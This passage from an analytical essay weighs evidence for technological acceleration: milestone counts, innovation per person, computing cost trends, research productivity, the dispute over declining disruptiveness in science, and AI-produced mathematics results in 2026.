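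Modis has also considered the memory argument. In a 2012 book chapter, he asked whether there might be no acceleration, after someone told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet. By 2025 he thought forgetting was a minor problem. He argued that the most important milestones should survive in memory and that his fit depends mostly on the six since the Renaissance, a period too short for any to have been forgotten. This addresses forgotten events fairly well, but it does less to address recent events that look more important now than they will in 500 years, which was the problem the Facebook suggestion raised.

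Modis's chapter *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* argued that exponential change would require more milestones in 2025 than in the whole twentieth century. Kurzweil and Vinge each replied with arguments that do not depend on the Countdown chart. Kurzweil did not defend the milestones and wrote that his thesis concerned the price and capacity of information technology. Vinge said the critical question was how much computation and software superhuman intelligence requires.

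### A hyperbola that ends in 2027

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov drew up another list of turning points in the history of life and civilisation. Andrey Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, who studies long-run social change in Moscow, re-analysed Kurzweil's series, and in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (2024) he reported fits of the form

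y = C/(t₀ − t),

where y is the number of milestones per year, t is the date and C is a constant. The singular date t₀ came out at about 2027. The fit looks superb, with an R² between 0.9989 and 0.9991 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The formula has nearly the same shape as von Foerster's for world population, and nearly the same final date.

A high R² is easy to get from data that run from billions of years down to decades, and most of the points barely constrain the final date, t₀. Moving t₀ from 2000 to 2045 changes the age of agriculture, on Modis's dating, by about 0.2%. The date therefore depends on the last few milestones, where the compiler's judgement matters most. If the memory argument is right, the hyperbola should also converge at or shortly after the time of writing. Schmidhuber's imaginary historian missed by 15 years, and people who made their lists around 2000 would miss by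 27.

Korotayev describes accelerating development on Earth that lasted about four billion years, until the early 1970s, and does not claim that the trend still holds. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* likewise treats the hyperbola as a trend that will bend, as population growth did. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* shows that the same milestones can fit either the first half of a logistic curve or the approach to a singularity.

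### Huebner's decline

Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, used the 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages listed in *The History of Science and Technology*, a reference book by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans. He counted the events in each year, divided by world population and called the result the rate of innovation. He reasoned that if technology has no limit, this rate should rise exponentially, because each generation has more to build on. If there is a limit, the rate should rise, peak and fall.

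Huebner found that the rate of innovation per person had fallen since the nineteenth century. The rate was highest in the decade centred on 1845, and a bell-shaped curve fitted to the yearly figures peaked in 1873. He concluded that the world had reached about 85% of the economic limit of technology, which is set by what people can afford to develop rather than by what physics allows, and would reach 95% in 2038. He also considered a limit set by the human brain, which an invention such as artificial intelligence might lift.

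As a check, Huebner divided patents granted to US residents by the US population. This series peaked in 1916, had fallen by half by 1985, as Reason (2005) reports, and then climbed back to 75% of its peak by 1999. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* adds that his main series correlates at 0.865 with figures from Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment*. Kurzweil also defends his data by citing agreement among independent lists, but the lists here agree on a decline.

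Most of the decline in Huebner's innovation rate comes from dividing by population. Huebner acknowledged that the twentieth century produced more innovations than the nineteenth, but that population grew faster. His fitted curve gives about 16 events a year per billion people in 1873 and about 9 in 1980. Multiplying by the population in each year gives about 21 events a year in 1873 and 41 in 1980. Data from the same book therefore show a fall of over 40% per person and a near doubling in total.

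Huebner argued that population was a cautious divisor. He said world output per head and spending on education grew faster over the twentieth century, so dividing by either would have made the decline steeper. He also thought the list overstated innovation in recent decades, since it includes 37 entries for space shuttle missions, most of which demonstrated little that was new.

The futurist John Smart accepted that the decline might be real but disputed its meaning. His review, quoted in a MetaFilter post titled *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), suggests that innovation by people may level off naturally as incomes rise and machines become more capable, because people turn to personal growth once technology meets most of their needs. On this view, the count falls because people want less innovation, and the fall is weak evidence of how much remains to invent. The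 two men's explanations fit the figures equally well, which is a weakness in both because neither Smart nor Huebner measured demand or the difficulty of inventing.

Huebner's best-known forecast was that in 2024 his curve would drop below three events per billion people, the highest rate of the Dark Ages. Arthur Magazine's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005) quotes him calling this the "dark ages point", though he added that a much larger population would still produce far more innovations than medieval people did. He also warned in the paper that he did not mean to predict exact years.

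Nobody seems to have extended the Bunch and Hellemans list to 2024, so the forecast remains untested by its own measure. The recovery in patents by 1999 was already evidence against a smooth decline. Modis's decision to treat AI as a milestone in 2023 also fits poorly with the forecast but doesn't refute it, because three events per billion people would still mean about 24 a year.

A much larger count gives a different history up to 1999. Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, used language models to identify 54,079 innovations in English Wikipedia. They found that world innovations per head had increased enormously over the very long run. In the United States the rate rose substantially over the past two centuries, while Huebner's American patent series fell after 1916. The rate stagnated in Britain after the First Industrial Revolution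 and in Germany after the 1930s. They stopped at 1999 because Wikipedia may not yet cover later innovations fully. Bunch and Hellemans, who published in 2004, may have missed recent innovations for the same reason, which would make the innovation rate in Huebner's final decades look lower than it was.

### The choices behind each count

| Count | Source of the list | What counts as one event | Divided by population? | Result |
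|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 15 lists, largely from Modis | A turning point in life or technology | No | Gaps shrink towards a singularity |
| Modis | Several lists, including his own | A cluster of major events | No | Change peaks around now |
| Korotayev | Kurzweil's series and Panov's | A turning point | No | Hyperbola towards 2027, acceleration until the early 1970s |
| Huebner, world | Bunch and Hellemans | An entry in a reference book | Yes | Peak in 1873 |
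| Huebner, United States | US Patent Office | A patent | Yes | Peak in 1916, partial recovery by 1999 |
| Buera and colleagues | English Wikipedia | An innovation with an article | Yes | Large rise over the very long run |

The date a list was compiled can bias a count in either direction. A short list of great turning points probably includes too many recent ones, because its author remembers more of the recent past. A long catalogue may include too few from the last few decades, because nobody has written the entries yet. Neither Kurzweil nor Huebner corrected for this, and in each case the likely error favours his conclusion.

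The size of an event is just as flexible. Modis puts the transistor, nuclear energy, the structure of DNA and Sputnik into one milestone. If he had counted them separately, the gaps in the mid-twentieth century would shrink to a few years and then widen again before the Internet. His 2025 list has a cluster so broad that the First World War belongs to a milestone dated 1896. Patents come with official dates and an exact number, but they vary enormously in value. One chart in *Inventive processes in nature* takes its first seven points from a timeline of inventions and its last two from patent applications, on the assumption that 2% of applications ever see real use. Doubling that percentage would double the modern rate of invention. (Citation-based measures of how novel a patent is try to avoid this problem.)

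Whether to divide a count of inventions by population depends on the question. Nordmann compared how much technological change he and his grandmother had lived through. The total count is the relevant one for that comparison, since a new medicine helps its users just as much in a world of eight billion people as in a world of one billion. A count per person is relevant to whether inventing has become harder, but the number of researchers would be a better divisor than world population, because most people never try to invent anything.

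## Computing power, and whether other technologies follow it

Singularitarians' best evidence of acceleration is the growth of computing power. Progress in computing can be measured by the number of calculations per second that a dollar buys, which is a more natural unit than a count of inventions, and the records go back to mechanical adding machines.

### A century of cheaper calculation

In 1999, before Kurzweil made the trend famous, the computer scientist Jim Gray wrote in *What Next?* that information technology had been growing exponentially for 100 years and that progress seemed to be accelerating. He added that, with storage doubling every 18 months, the next 18 months would bring as much new storage as people had built until then. That is true of any steady exponential, though, so it isn't a sign of acceleration in the strict sense.

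Kurzweil used his 2001 chart to claim strict acceleration. His updated chart in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) runs from 1939 to 2023 and ends with a chip that Google designed for AI. Its points lie fairly close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the growth looks more like a steady exponential than the double exponential he had fitted earlier. The unit has also changed, because AI chips gain much of their speed from less precise arithmetic.

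The Yale economist William Nordhaus compiled a separate history in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), and his curve is much less smooth. He collected prices and speeds for 253 devices. He set the speed of a person with pencil and paper at one, timed the early machines on addition, and linked them to modern computers through a chain of more demanding tests. The inflation-adjusted price of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006. He also estimated a trend for each period, which gives these rates when converted to ordinary percentages.

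| Period | Yearly fall in the cost of a calculation | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% (perhaps zero) | Over 100 years |
| 1945–1955 | 36% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 35% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 30% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 19% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 52% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 46% | 1.1 years |

These figures show progress in computing speeding up twice, in the mid-1940s and the mid-1980s, and slowing down in between. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown. The trend shows dramatic acceleration if measured from 1900, but deceleration if measured only from 1945 to 1985.

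Nordhaus disagrees with Kurzweil mainly about the years before the Second World War. Kurzweil's formula implies that a dollar bought about 6,000 times as much calculation in 1940 as in 1900, while Nordhaus's pre-war trend implies a gain of about a quarter over the same period. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002), an earlier version of the work, put the improvement over the whole century before the war at perhaps tenfold. Nordhaus warned that his figures before 1945 could contain large errors, but only an enormous error would close the gap between his estimate and Kurzweil's.

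Even recent figures depend on the test used. Nordhaus found that performance per dollar for the same 30 personal computers, tested over 11 months, rose at an annual rate of 46% on one set of office tasks and 27% on another. He thought his series probably understated the long-run gain, because no machine of 1900 could have done most of the tasks computers now do.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested statistically whether the doubling time had shrunk. They took six series of record performances, for data storage, bandwidth and speed of calculation, each with and without an adjustment for cost. Five of the six reach back to the nineteenth century. To each series they fitted the curve

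y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ),

where y is performance, t is the date, and the other letters are constants. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year until it reaches zero, and y becomes infinite on a definite date. (With λ at −1 the curve is a hyperbola, almost the same as von Foerster's for population.) The best value of λ was clearly negative in all six cases, so they rejected the plain exponential.

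This is probably the best statistical evidence for acceleration in the strict sense, but it doesn't establish what kind of acceleration happened. Nagy and his colleagues also tried two exponentials joined at the best-fitting date. After a penalty for the extra constants, this model scored better than the curve above on five of the six series, but the margins were too small to settle the matter. It describes a single jump to a faster rate, which is roughly what Nordhaus found around 1944. The estimated dates at which the curve above would reach infinity were too uncertain to be useful. The data came from a collection published in 2006, so the test could not cover the change that was just beginning then.

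### Slower doublings after 2005

For decades, engineers could double the number of transistors on a chip without increasing its power use, because smaller transistors needed proportionally less power. This relationship, known as Dennard scaling, ended around 2004. Chips would have overheated if their clock speeds had kept rising, so manufacturers put several processor cores on each chip instead. Extra cores speed up work that can be split into parts, but they do little for a task whose steps must run in order.

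Coyle and Hampton (2023), two economists at the University of Cambridge, extended Nordhaus's work through this period in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*. They matched the prices of processors to their scores on standard tests, some of which measure how long one task takes and others how much work gets done when many tasks run at once. They added prices from the research institute Epoch AI for graphics processors (GPUs), which do many simple calculations in parallel and now run most AI. The table converts their rates into the time it took for a dollar to buy twice as much computing.

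| Measure | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processors, one task (whole numbers) | 2.7 years | 4.8 years | 12.5 years (perhaps no gain) |
| Ordinary processors, one task (decimals) | 1.9 years | 3.6 years | Cost rose |
| Ordinary processors, many tasks (whole numbers) | 1.2 years | 2.8 years | 5.9 years |
| Ordinary processors, many tasks (decimals) | 1.2 years | 2.9 years | 7.2 years |
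| GPUs | – | 2.1 years (from 2006) | 3.7 years |

The doubling time lengthened in every row. Coyle and Hampton date the slowdown to the mid-2010s "but not earlier" in their abstract. That fits the raw speed of processors running many tasks, but not their estimates of cost, which fell only about half as fast after 2005 as before. Their processor tests mostly cover high-end servers, so phones and home computers may have followed a different path.

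AI Impacts had reached a similar result in 2017. It estimated that computing had become ten times cheaper roughly every four years over the previous quarter-century, but that the same drop in price had recently been taking 10 to 16 years.

GPUs are a reasonable candidate for Kurzweil's next computing paradigm, but his formula required a doubling time of 11 months by 2022, and GPUs took about four times as long. From 2006 to 2022, the formula gives a gain of more than 50,000-fold, while Coyle and Hampton's GPU trend gives about 70-fold. Including chips built for low-precision AI arithmetic would narrow the gap but seems unlikely to close it for computing in general.

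Transistor counts show no acceleration in the strict sense, even before 2005. In 1965 Moore forecast a doubling every year, and in 1975 he lengthened the doubling period to two years. According to *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*, the first logic chip in 1971 had 2,300 transistors and the Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million. That is a doubling almost exactly every two years.

Total installed computing power has grown much faster than any of these measures. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the combined power of Nvidia's AI chips had doubled about every ten months since 2019. It estimated that performance per dollar improved by only about 30% a year, doubling in a little over two and a half years. Most of the difference comes from increased spending, which also drove the acceleration in Kurzweil's equations.

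Users may notice less of the gain than these figures suggest. *On Phenomenology of Complex Scientific Systems* (2011) lists a wry rule among programmers that the speed of commercial software halves every 18 months, which would cancel the gains from Moore's law.

### A schedule for the industry

Nordmann argued that chip makers kept Moore's law going by using it as a road map. Using past trends to plan future technology is older than the chip industry. The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* recounts that in the early 1950s the US Air Force looked for patterns in past progress to work out which future aircraft it should fund.

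A schedule of this kind is enough to produce exponential growth. *On Phenomenology of Complex Scientific Systems* explains that engineers often set the goal for each step as a percentage gain over the last one. If each step improves performance by m per cent, n steps multiply it by (1 + m/100)^n, and if the steps also take equal time, the doubling time is constant. Better computers don't have to contribute to better design for this to happen. But the companies have to keep meeting the target, and each step costs more. The same article says the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, and Nagy and his colleagues cite an estimate of three. The number of researchers has also grown.

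The investor Steve Jurvetson gives a good reply in *transcending moores law* (2009). He wrote that each point on Kurzweil's chart was an attempt to build the best computer with the tools of the day, by people who did not know they were on a curve. Nordhaus's figures support this, because costs were already falling by about 35% a year in the two decades before Moore published his forecast. But the figures go against Jurvetson's claim that the Depression and the world wars made no meaningful difference to the trend. The largest break in the record comes in 1944, when governments at war were paying for the first electronic computers.

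The road map therefore can't explain why calculation became cheap in the first place. It may well explain why the later trend was so regular, and that regularity is a large part of why people extend the curve. But Moore himself said in 2005 that his trend could not continue indefinitely because of "the nature of exponentials", according to *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth*.

### Fifty-three other technologies

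Popular authors often treat computing as typical of technology. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, by MIRI, a research group concerned with the risks of AI, agrees that exponential trends are surprisingly common but gives several examples of writers overgeneralizing about them. *The Second Machine Age*, for instance, describes technical progress in general as exponential and makes an exception for batteries because they are chemical rather than digital.

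In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) gathered cost records for 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. The remaining 53 include about 39 chemicals and metals, most of which became cheaper at a fairly constant percentage rate. Exponential progress is therefore not unique to digital technology, though its rate differs between technologies.

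| Technology | Years of data | Yearly change in cost | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −57% | 10 months |
| Hard disks | 20 | −44% | 14 months |
| Transistors | 38 | −39% | 17 months |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 37 | −36% | 18 months |
| Laser diodes | 13 | −30% | 23 months |
| Polyester fibre | 13 | −11% | 6 years |
| Solar panels | 34 | −10% | 7 years |
| Cars (US) | 21 | −8% | 9 years |
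| Milk (US) | 79 | −2% | 35 years |

Of the 53 technologies, only those in the first five rows had costs that fell by more than about 11% a year. No technology's rate of decline was between those of laser diodes and polyester fibre. The median technology became about 7% cheaper each year, which halves its cost in a decade. The 13 that Farmer and Lafond left out included crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity. The cost of nuclear electricity in the United States rose by a factor of two or three. The price of coal has shown no clear trend in 150 years.

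Even this may overstate how fast technology as a whole improves. Farmer and Lafond chose technologies mainly because data existed, and people are more likely to keep a long record of something that is changing. The chemical data come from a consulting firm's book published in 1972, so they do not cover later years. The data also understate some progress, because televisions and cars have improved in ways that their prices do not show.

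Farmer and Lafond wanted to know how well anyone could have forecast these costs. They put themselves in each past year, took the average yearly change over the previous five years, and extended it for up to 20 years. In their model the logarithm of the cost, y, follows a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ,

where μ is the technology's own steady rate and nₜ is that year's random shock. Shocks accumulate, so forecasts get worse with distance, and the model predicted how much worse rather accurately across 6,391 forecasts.

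Farmer and Lafond's results also provide a test of acceleration, although they didn't present them as one. If technologies were generally speeding up, costs would tend to come in below the forecasts. Forecasts of up to 11 years showed no significant error in either direction. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though few of the series are long enough to test such long forecasts well. This is evidence against a general acceleration over a decade or two, but it doesn't rule out a slow one over a century. Farmer and Lafond cite the long-run studies of computing as a sign that a constant rate may hold only for 50 years or less.

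A constant rate of progress may also depend on something other than time. Under Wright's law, the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time its total past production doubles. If production grows exponentially, cost falls exponentially, and nobody can tell Wright's law from Moore's law by looking at costs alone. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, found that the two laws forecast almost equally well for this reason. In a later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Wright's law did only slightly better, and the two sets of forecasts usually erred in the same direction. If demand stopped growing, progress that depended on time would continue at the same pace, while progress that depended on production would slow down.

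The choice of what to measure can create a trend as well as hide one. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019) reports superexponential improvement in small arms, from bows to modern rifles, over 800 years. Its measure combines several attributes of each weapon. The paper fits the formula for combining them and the growth curve together, to the same data, which makes a smooth curve less surprising. Projectile energy, which is a physical quantity rather than a constructed measure, follows no such trend.

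### Cheap sequencing and expensive drugs

DNA sequencing is the best case for acceleration outside electronics. In Farmer and Lafond's data, its cost fell faster than that of transistors, though it was also the most erratic series. They found that technologies that improved quickly usually had large swings as well. Kurzweil can fairly claim DNA sequencing as an example of biology becoming an information technology.

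Nordmann's lab-on-a-chip example also raises the question of what cheaper measurements lead to. In 2012, Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, a total fall of about 80-fold after inflation. They called this Eroom's law, after "Moore" spelled backwards. The decline runs counter to a popular book's claim, quoted by MIRI, that "almost every component of medicine is now an information technology" and therefore improves exponentially.

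During the same decades, sequencing, chemical screening and computing all became vastly cheaper. Scannell and his colleagues suggested several reasons why output fell anyway. A new drug has to be better than the good drugs already on sale, for example, and regulators ask for more evidence than they once did. Taking more measurements per drop of blood eases neither problem. Approvals are a crude measure, since a cure for hepatitis C counts the same as a minor drug, and the decline stopped around 2010. But sixty years of decline strongly supports Nordmann's point that a fast trend in one input need not carry over to the result people want.

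### From two bits a minute to speech

His other example was the brain-machine interface, a device that lets a person control a computer with brain signals. According to Nordmann, people could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or five letters, in 2006. He reported the argument that, at this rate of progress, such interfaces would be as fast as speech by 2020.

The trend would reach the speed of speech around 2013, not 2020. An increase from 2 to 40 bits a minute in four years is a doubling every 11 months. At eight bits a letter and five letters a word, English spoken at 150 words a minute comes to 6,000 bits a minute, which is 150 times the 2006 figure. Growing that much would take 6.7 years at the same rate. By 2020 the trend would have reached 1.4 million bits a minute, over 200 times the speed of speech.

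To match speech in 2020, the speed would have to double about every two years, the pace of Moore's law. The forecaster, whom Nordmann did not name, may have borrowed that pace from chips. If the speed instead rose along a straight line through the same two points, matching speech would take over 600 years. Two measurements are very little evidence for the forecast, whichever curve the forecaster used.

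No interface matched speech in 2013 or 2020. In August 2023 two teams reported in *Nature* that brain implants had let paralysed women communicate much faster than before. The Stanford University team reached 62 words a minute and the University of California, San Francisco, team reached 78. Both systems got about a quarter of the words wrong, Stanford's with a vocabulary of 125,000 words and San Francisco's with about 1,000. The 2006 rate was one word a minute on Nordmann's figures, so the speed had doubled a little faster than every three years. That progress was rapid, at about a third of the pace the first two data points suggested.

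Later work improved accuracy and reduced delay. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported an implant that got about 97% of words right, at roughly 32 words a minute, and in 2025 it reported one that produced a synthetic voice almost without delay. A chart of speed alone would show no progress from these two results, although a patient might well prefer either implant to a faster one that gets every fourth word wrong.

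Nordmann was right to distrust the forecast, but his reason has held up less well. He thought a true "mind-machine interface" would require much more knowledge of how particular thoughts relate to processes in the brain. The implants, which help people who can no longer speak, mostly avoid this problem. They record from areas that control the muscles of speech while the person tries to talk, and software learns which signals go with which sounds. The hope in the US government report that Nordmann criticised was more ambitious. It was that people who can already talk would be able to communicate faster than speech, and none of these implants comes close to that.

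## Scientific output and research productivity

Scientific progress has no unit as convenient as calculations per dollar. People who argue about its pace usually count researchers, papers or discoveries, and often assume that a rise in one means a rise in the others. The number of researchers, or the money spent on them, measures effort, and the number of papers measures how much they write. Discoveries matter most to the dispute over acceleration but are also the hardest to count, as Huebner's list of inventions showed.

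### Three centuries of papers

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, pioneered the measurement of scientific growth. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), he traced the number of scientific journals from about 10 in the mid-1700s to 100 around 1800, 1,000 by the mid-1800s and 10,000 by 1900. The number grew tenfold every 50 years, which means it doubled about every 15 years.

Price also popularised the remark that 80 to 90% of all the scientists who ever lived are alive now. This follows from steady exponential growth, so it is not evidence of acceleration. If the number of scientists doubles every 15 years and a career lasts 45, each career spans three doublings, and seven out of eight scientists in history are still at work. Price pointed out that the same was true in earlier centuries.

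Derek de Solla Price expected the growth of science to level off, because otherwise there would eventually be more scientists than people. Growth in the number of papers has not yet levelled off. In *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020) combined four databases and found that publications had grown by an average of 4.1% a year since the beginnings of modern science, doubling every 17.3 years. A model that allowed different growth rates in different periods fitted the data better. In the earliest period, publications doubled every 24.5 years, and since about 1950 they have doubled roughly every 14. Bornmann and his colleagues linked the changes in growth rate to events such as industrialisation and the Second World War.

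The growth rate has risen since the earliest period, but the post-war rate is barely higher than the one Price found for journals before 1900. This looks more like a few changes in the growth rate than a doubling time that keeps shrinking.

An earlier study by Bornmann and Mutz (2015) estimated growth from the works cited in recent papers, grouped by age. It seemed to show much stronger acceleration, with growth below 1% a year until the mid-eighteenth century, 2 to 3% until the period between the world wars, and 8 to 9% after that. But researchers rarely cite very old papers, so the distant past looks emptier than it was, as it does in lists of milestones. Counting the papers themselves reduces this bias, though databases also miss some early publications.

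Even a perfect count of papers would measure discovery poorly, because the count rises when researchers split one result into three papers or when universities hire people with long publication lists.

### More researchers for the same growth

The best-known attempt to compare effort with results comes from four economists. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, started from the equation

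growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers.

Research productivity is the percentage growth rate of a technology, or of a whole economy's productivity, divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. That number is research spending divided by the pay of skilled workers, so a pay rise doesn't count as extra research.

Computer chips are a clear example of falling research productivity. The density of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the number of researchers needed to sustain that pace grew more than 18-fold between the early 1970s and 2014. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of more than 18. Over about 21 doublings, each one took on average roughly 14% more researchers than the one before.

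The economists also looked at crop yields, new drugs, deaths from cancer and heart disease, and the growth of individual firms. They examined separate cases because a country's total number of researchers could rise as research spread to more products, even if each product was as easy to improve as ever. Research productivity fell in nearly all of these cases too. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, by Clancy, reviews this evidence alongside that of other papers, and its title summarizes the findings reasonably well.

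For the United States as a whole, they found that the effective number of researchers had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen 41-fold. Warsh, in *The great productivity stagnation*, quotes their summary that research productivity "falls in half every 13 years". That matches the 41-fold fall, which is a little over five halvings in about 70 years. The two figures also imply that productivity growth fell by a factor of about 1.8, because research effort did not rise enough to offset the decline. Chips, by contrast, kept improving at a steady rate, though this took ever more research effort.

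Both sides of the singularity debate can use these results. The 18-fold rise in research effort strongly supports Nordmann's view that heavy spending kept Moore's law going. The results also count against a law of accelerating returns in which each advance makes the next one easier. But chips did keep improving for over 40 years. *Draft for comment*, an essay on the economists' paper, argues that outsiders have misread the paper as a forecast of stagnation, when growth can stay steady even as ideas become harder to find, as long as research effort keeps rising.

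More research effort can sustain growth, but the effort would have to rise very quickly. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports economists' estimate that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant. The number of human researchers can't keep doubling forever. If AI systems can do research, the effective number of researchers could grow much faster than the population. Whether that growth would outpace the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas is central to the argument about an intelligence explosion.

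The fall in research productivity also depends on measuring progress in percentages. If transistor density doubles every two years, it rises about three-million-fold in 43 years. So the number of transistors per chip that each researcher adds in a year rose by a factor of about 160,000, while research productivity as the economists define it fell by a factor of 18. Percentages are better for testing claims of acceleration in the strict sense. But anyone who says that chip researchers became less productive should specify that they are measuring progress in percentages.

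### The dispute over disruptive science

Researchers can also study discoveries by looking at what later authors cite. In *Nature* in 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported that papers and patents had become much less "disruptive" over time. The idea is that a disruptive work makes its predecessors obsolete, so later authors cite it without citing them, whereas they cite a consolidating work together with the predecessors it builds on.

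They measured this with the CD index, usually over the five years after publication. It looks at all later works that cite the paper, its references, or both:

CD = (works citing only the paper − works citing the paper and its references) / all of these later works.

The denominator includes works that cite the paper's references but not the paper itself. The score runs from −1 (consolidating) to 1 (disruptive).

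| Paper | Cited alone | Cited with its references | Only its references cited | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly disruptive | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Mostly consolidating | 2 | 6 | 2 | −0.4 |
| No references in the database | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Park, Leahey and Funk analysed about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Between 1945 and 2010, the average disruptiveness score for papers fell by 92% in the social sciences and by 100% in the physical sciences, from 0.36 to about zero. Between 1980 and 2010, the average for patents fell by 79% to 92%, depending on the field. The group's preprint, *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), reports that the decline was steepest in the early decades and that patents began to stabilise between 2000 and 2005. It also reports that titles used a narrower range of words over time and combined them in more familiar ways. This evidence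 is useful because it does not depend on citations.

The dispute concerns the last row of the table. If a database lists no references for a paper, no later paper can be recorded as citing both it and its references, so one citation is enough for a perfect disruptiveness score. Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found many such records in the data. A plotting error had left them out of the published charts of the scores, although they remained in the averages. Most of the original documents did have references, which the database had failed to record. These faulty records became rarer over time, and Holst and colleagues attributed the reported decline in disruptiveness to this change.

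Suppose ordinary papers always score 0.02 on average, while papers with missing references score 1. If the share of papers with missing references falls from 10% to 1%, the overall average falls by 75%, from 0.118 to 0.030, even though nothing about science has changed.

Park, Leahey and Funk replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that the decline remained statistically significant and large enough to matter when they left out works without references. They said the critics' preferred dataset contained nearly three times as many of these works as their own, and that the critics' own regression, designed to correct the problem, still showed a decline. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), a list of studies, makes the same point about the regression and reports significant declines for both papers and patents, but it shares material with the reply, so it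 isn't an independent judgement. With millions of papers, even a very small decline can be statistically significant.

The list includes many other studies that find a decline, but a lot of them apply the same index to the same few databases. One, covering 29 million articles, found that the average index value fell from 0.09 in 1950 to 0.03 in 2016. Another compared the index for patents with a measure of breakthroughs based on the patents' text, and found that the index fell steadily while the text measure rose and fell with the economy.

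The average probably did fall, but by less than the original percentages suggest. Longer reference lists also bias the scores of newer papers downward, because they give later authors more chances to cite one of a paper's references, which lowers that paper's score.

It is also unclear how much the decline reflects the pace of discovery. Park, Leahey and Funk found that the number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant while the total number of papers soared, so the average score fell partly because there were more of the less disruptive papers. Important papers can also have low scores. The 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham that made it practical to calculate the behaviour of electrons in materials scores −0.22, and Kohn later won a Nobel Prize for this line of work.

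### Mathematics in 2026

In October 2025 a manager at OpenAI announced that its GPT-5 model had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found existing solutions that the person who runs a website of Erdős problems had missed. Claims made in 2026 are much bigger, and some have far better evidence.

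Much of that evidence involves Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians can write a proof so that a computer checks every step. The check can still mislead people if the checker has a bug, the proof relies on an extra assumption, or the formal statement doesn't mean what its author says it does. Writing such proofs also used to take a lot of work. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes volunteers with a few free hours at weekends "slowly but surely" formalising the prime number theorem, which mathematicians first proved in 1896.

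On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down, with the velocity becoming infinite in a finite time. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* says that the proof addresses statements C and D of the official problem description. These statements allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, so the proof does not by itself show that the equations can break down without one.

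OpenAI ran about 10,000 AI agents on the problem for 88 hours, and formalising the proof in Lean took another 17 hours. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that the Lean code compiled and that mathematicians generally believe the proof but found its 166 pages close to unreadable. NPR estimates that the computing cost $6 million to $10 million, based on OpenAI's public prices. Very few people worked on the proof, but by the method Bloom and his colleagues used, with a researcher costing $200,000 a year, the computing was equivalent to 30 to 50 researcher-years of effort, not counting the cost of building the model.

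It is also hard to say how much sooner the answer came because of OpenAI. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, a rival AI company, had worked on the problem for almost a year with AI tools from both companies. According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, they had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI started work after hearing rumours of a solution. Buckmaster believes that OpenAI knew more about their approach than it admitted, while OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs. Either way, a solution seems to have been close.

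On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists claims on famous problems, such as the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, roughly one group for every 11 problems. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

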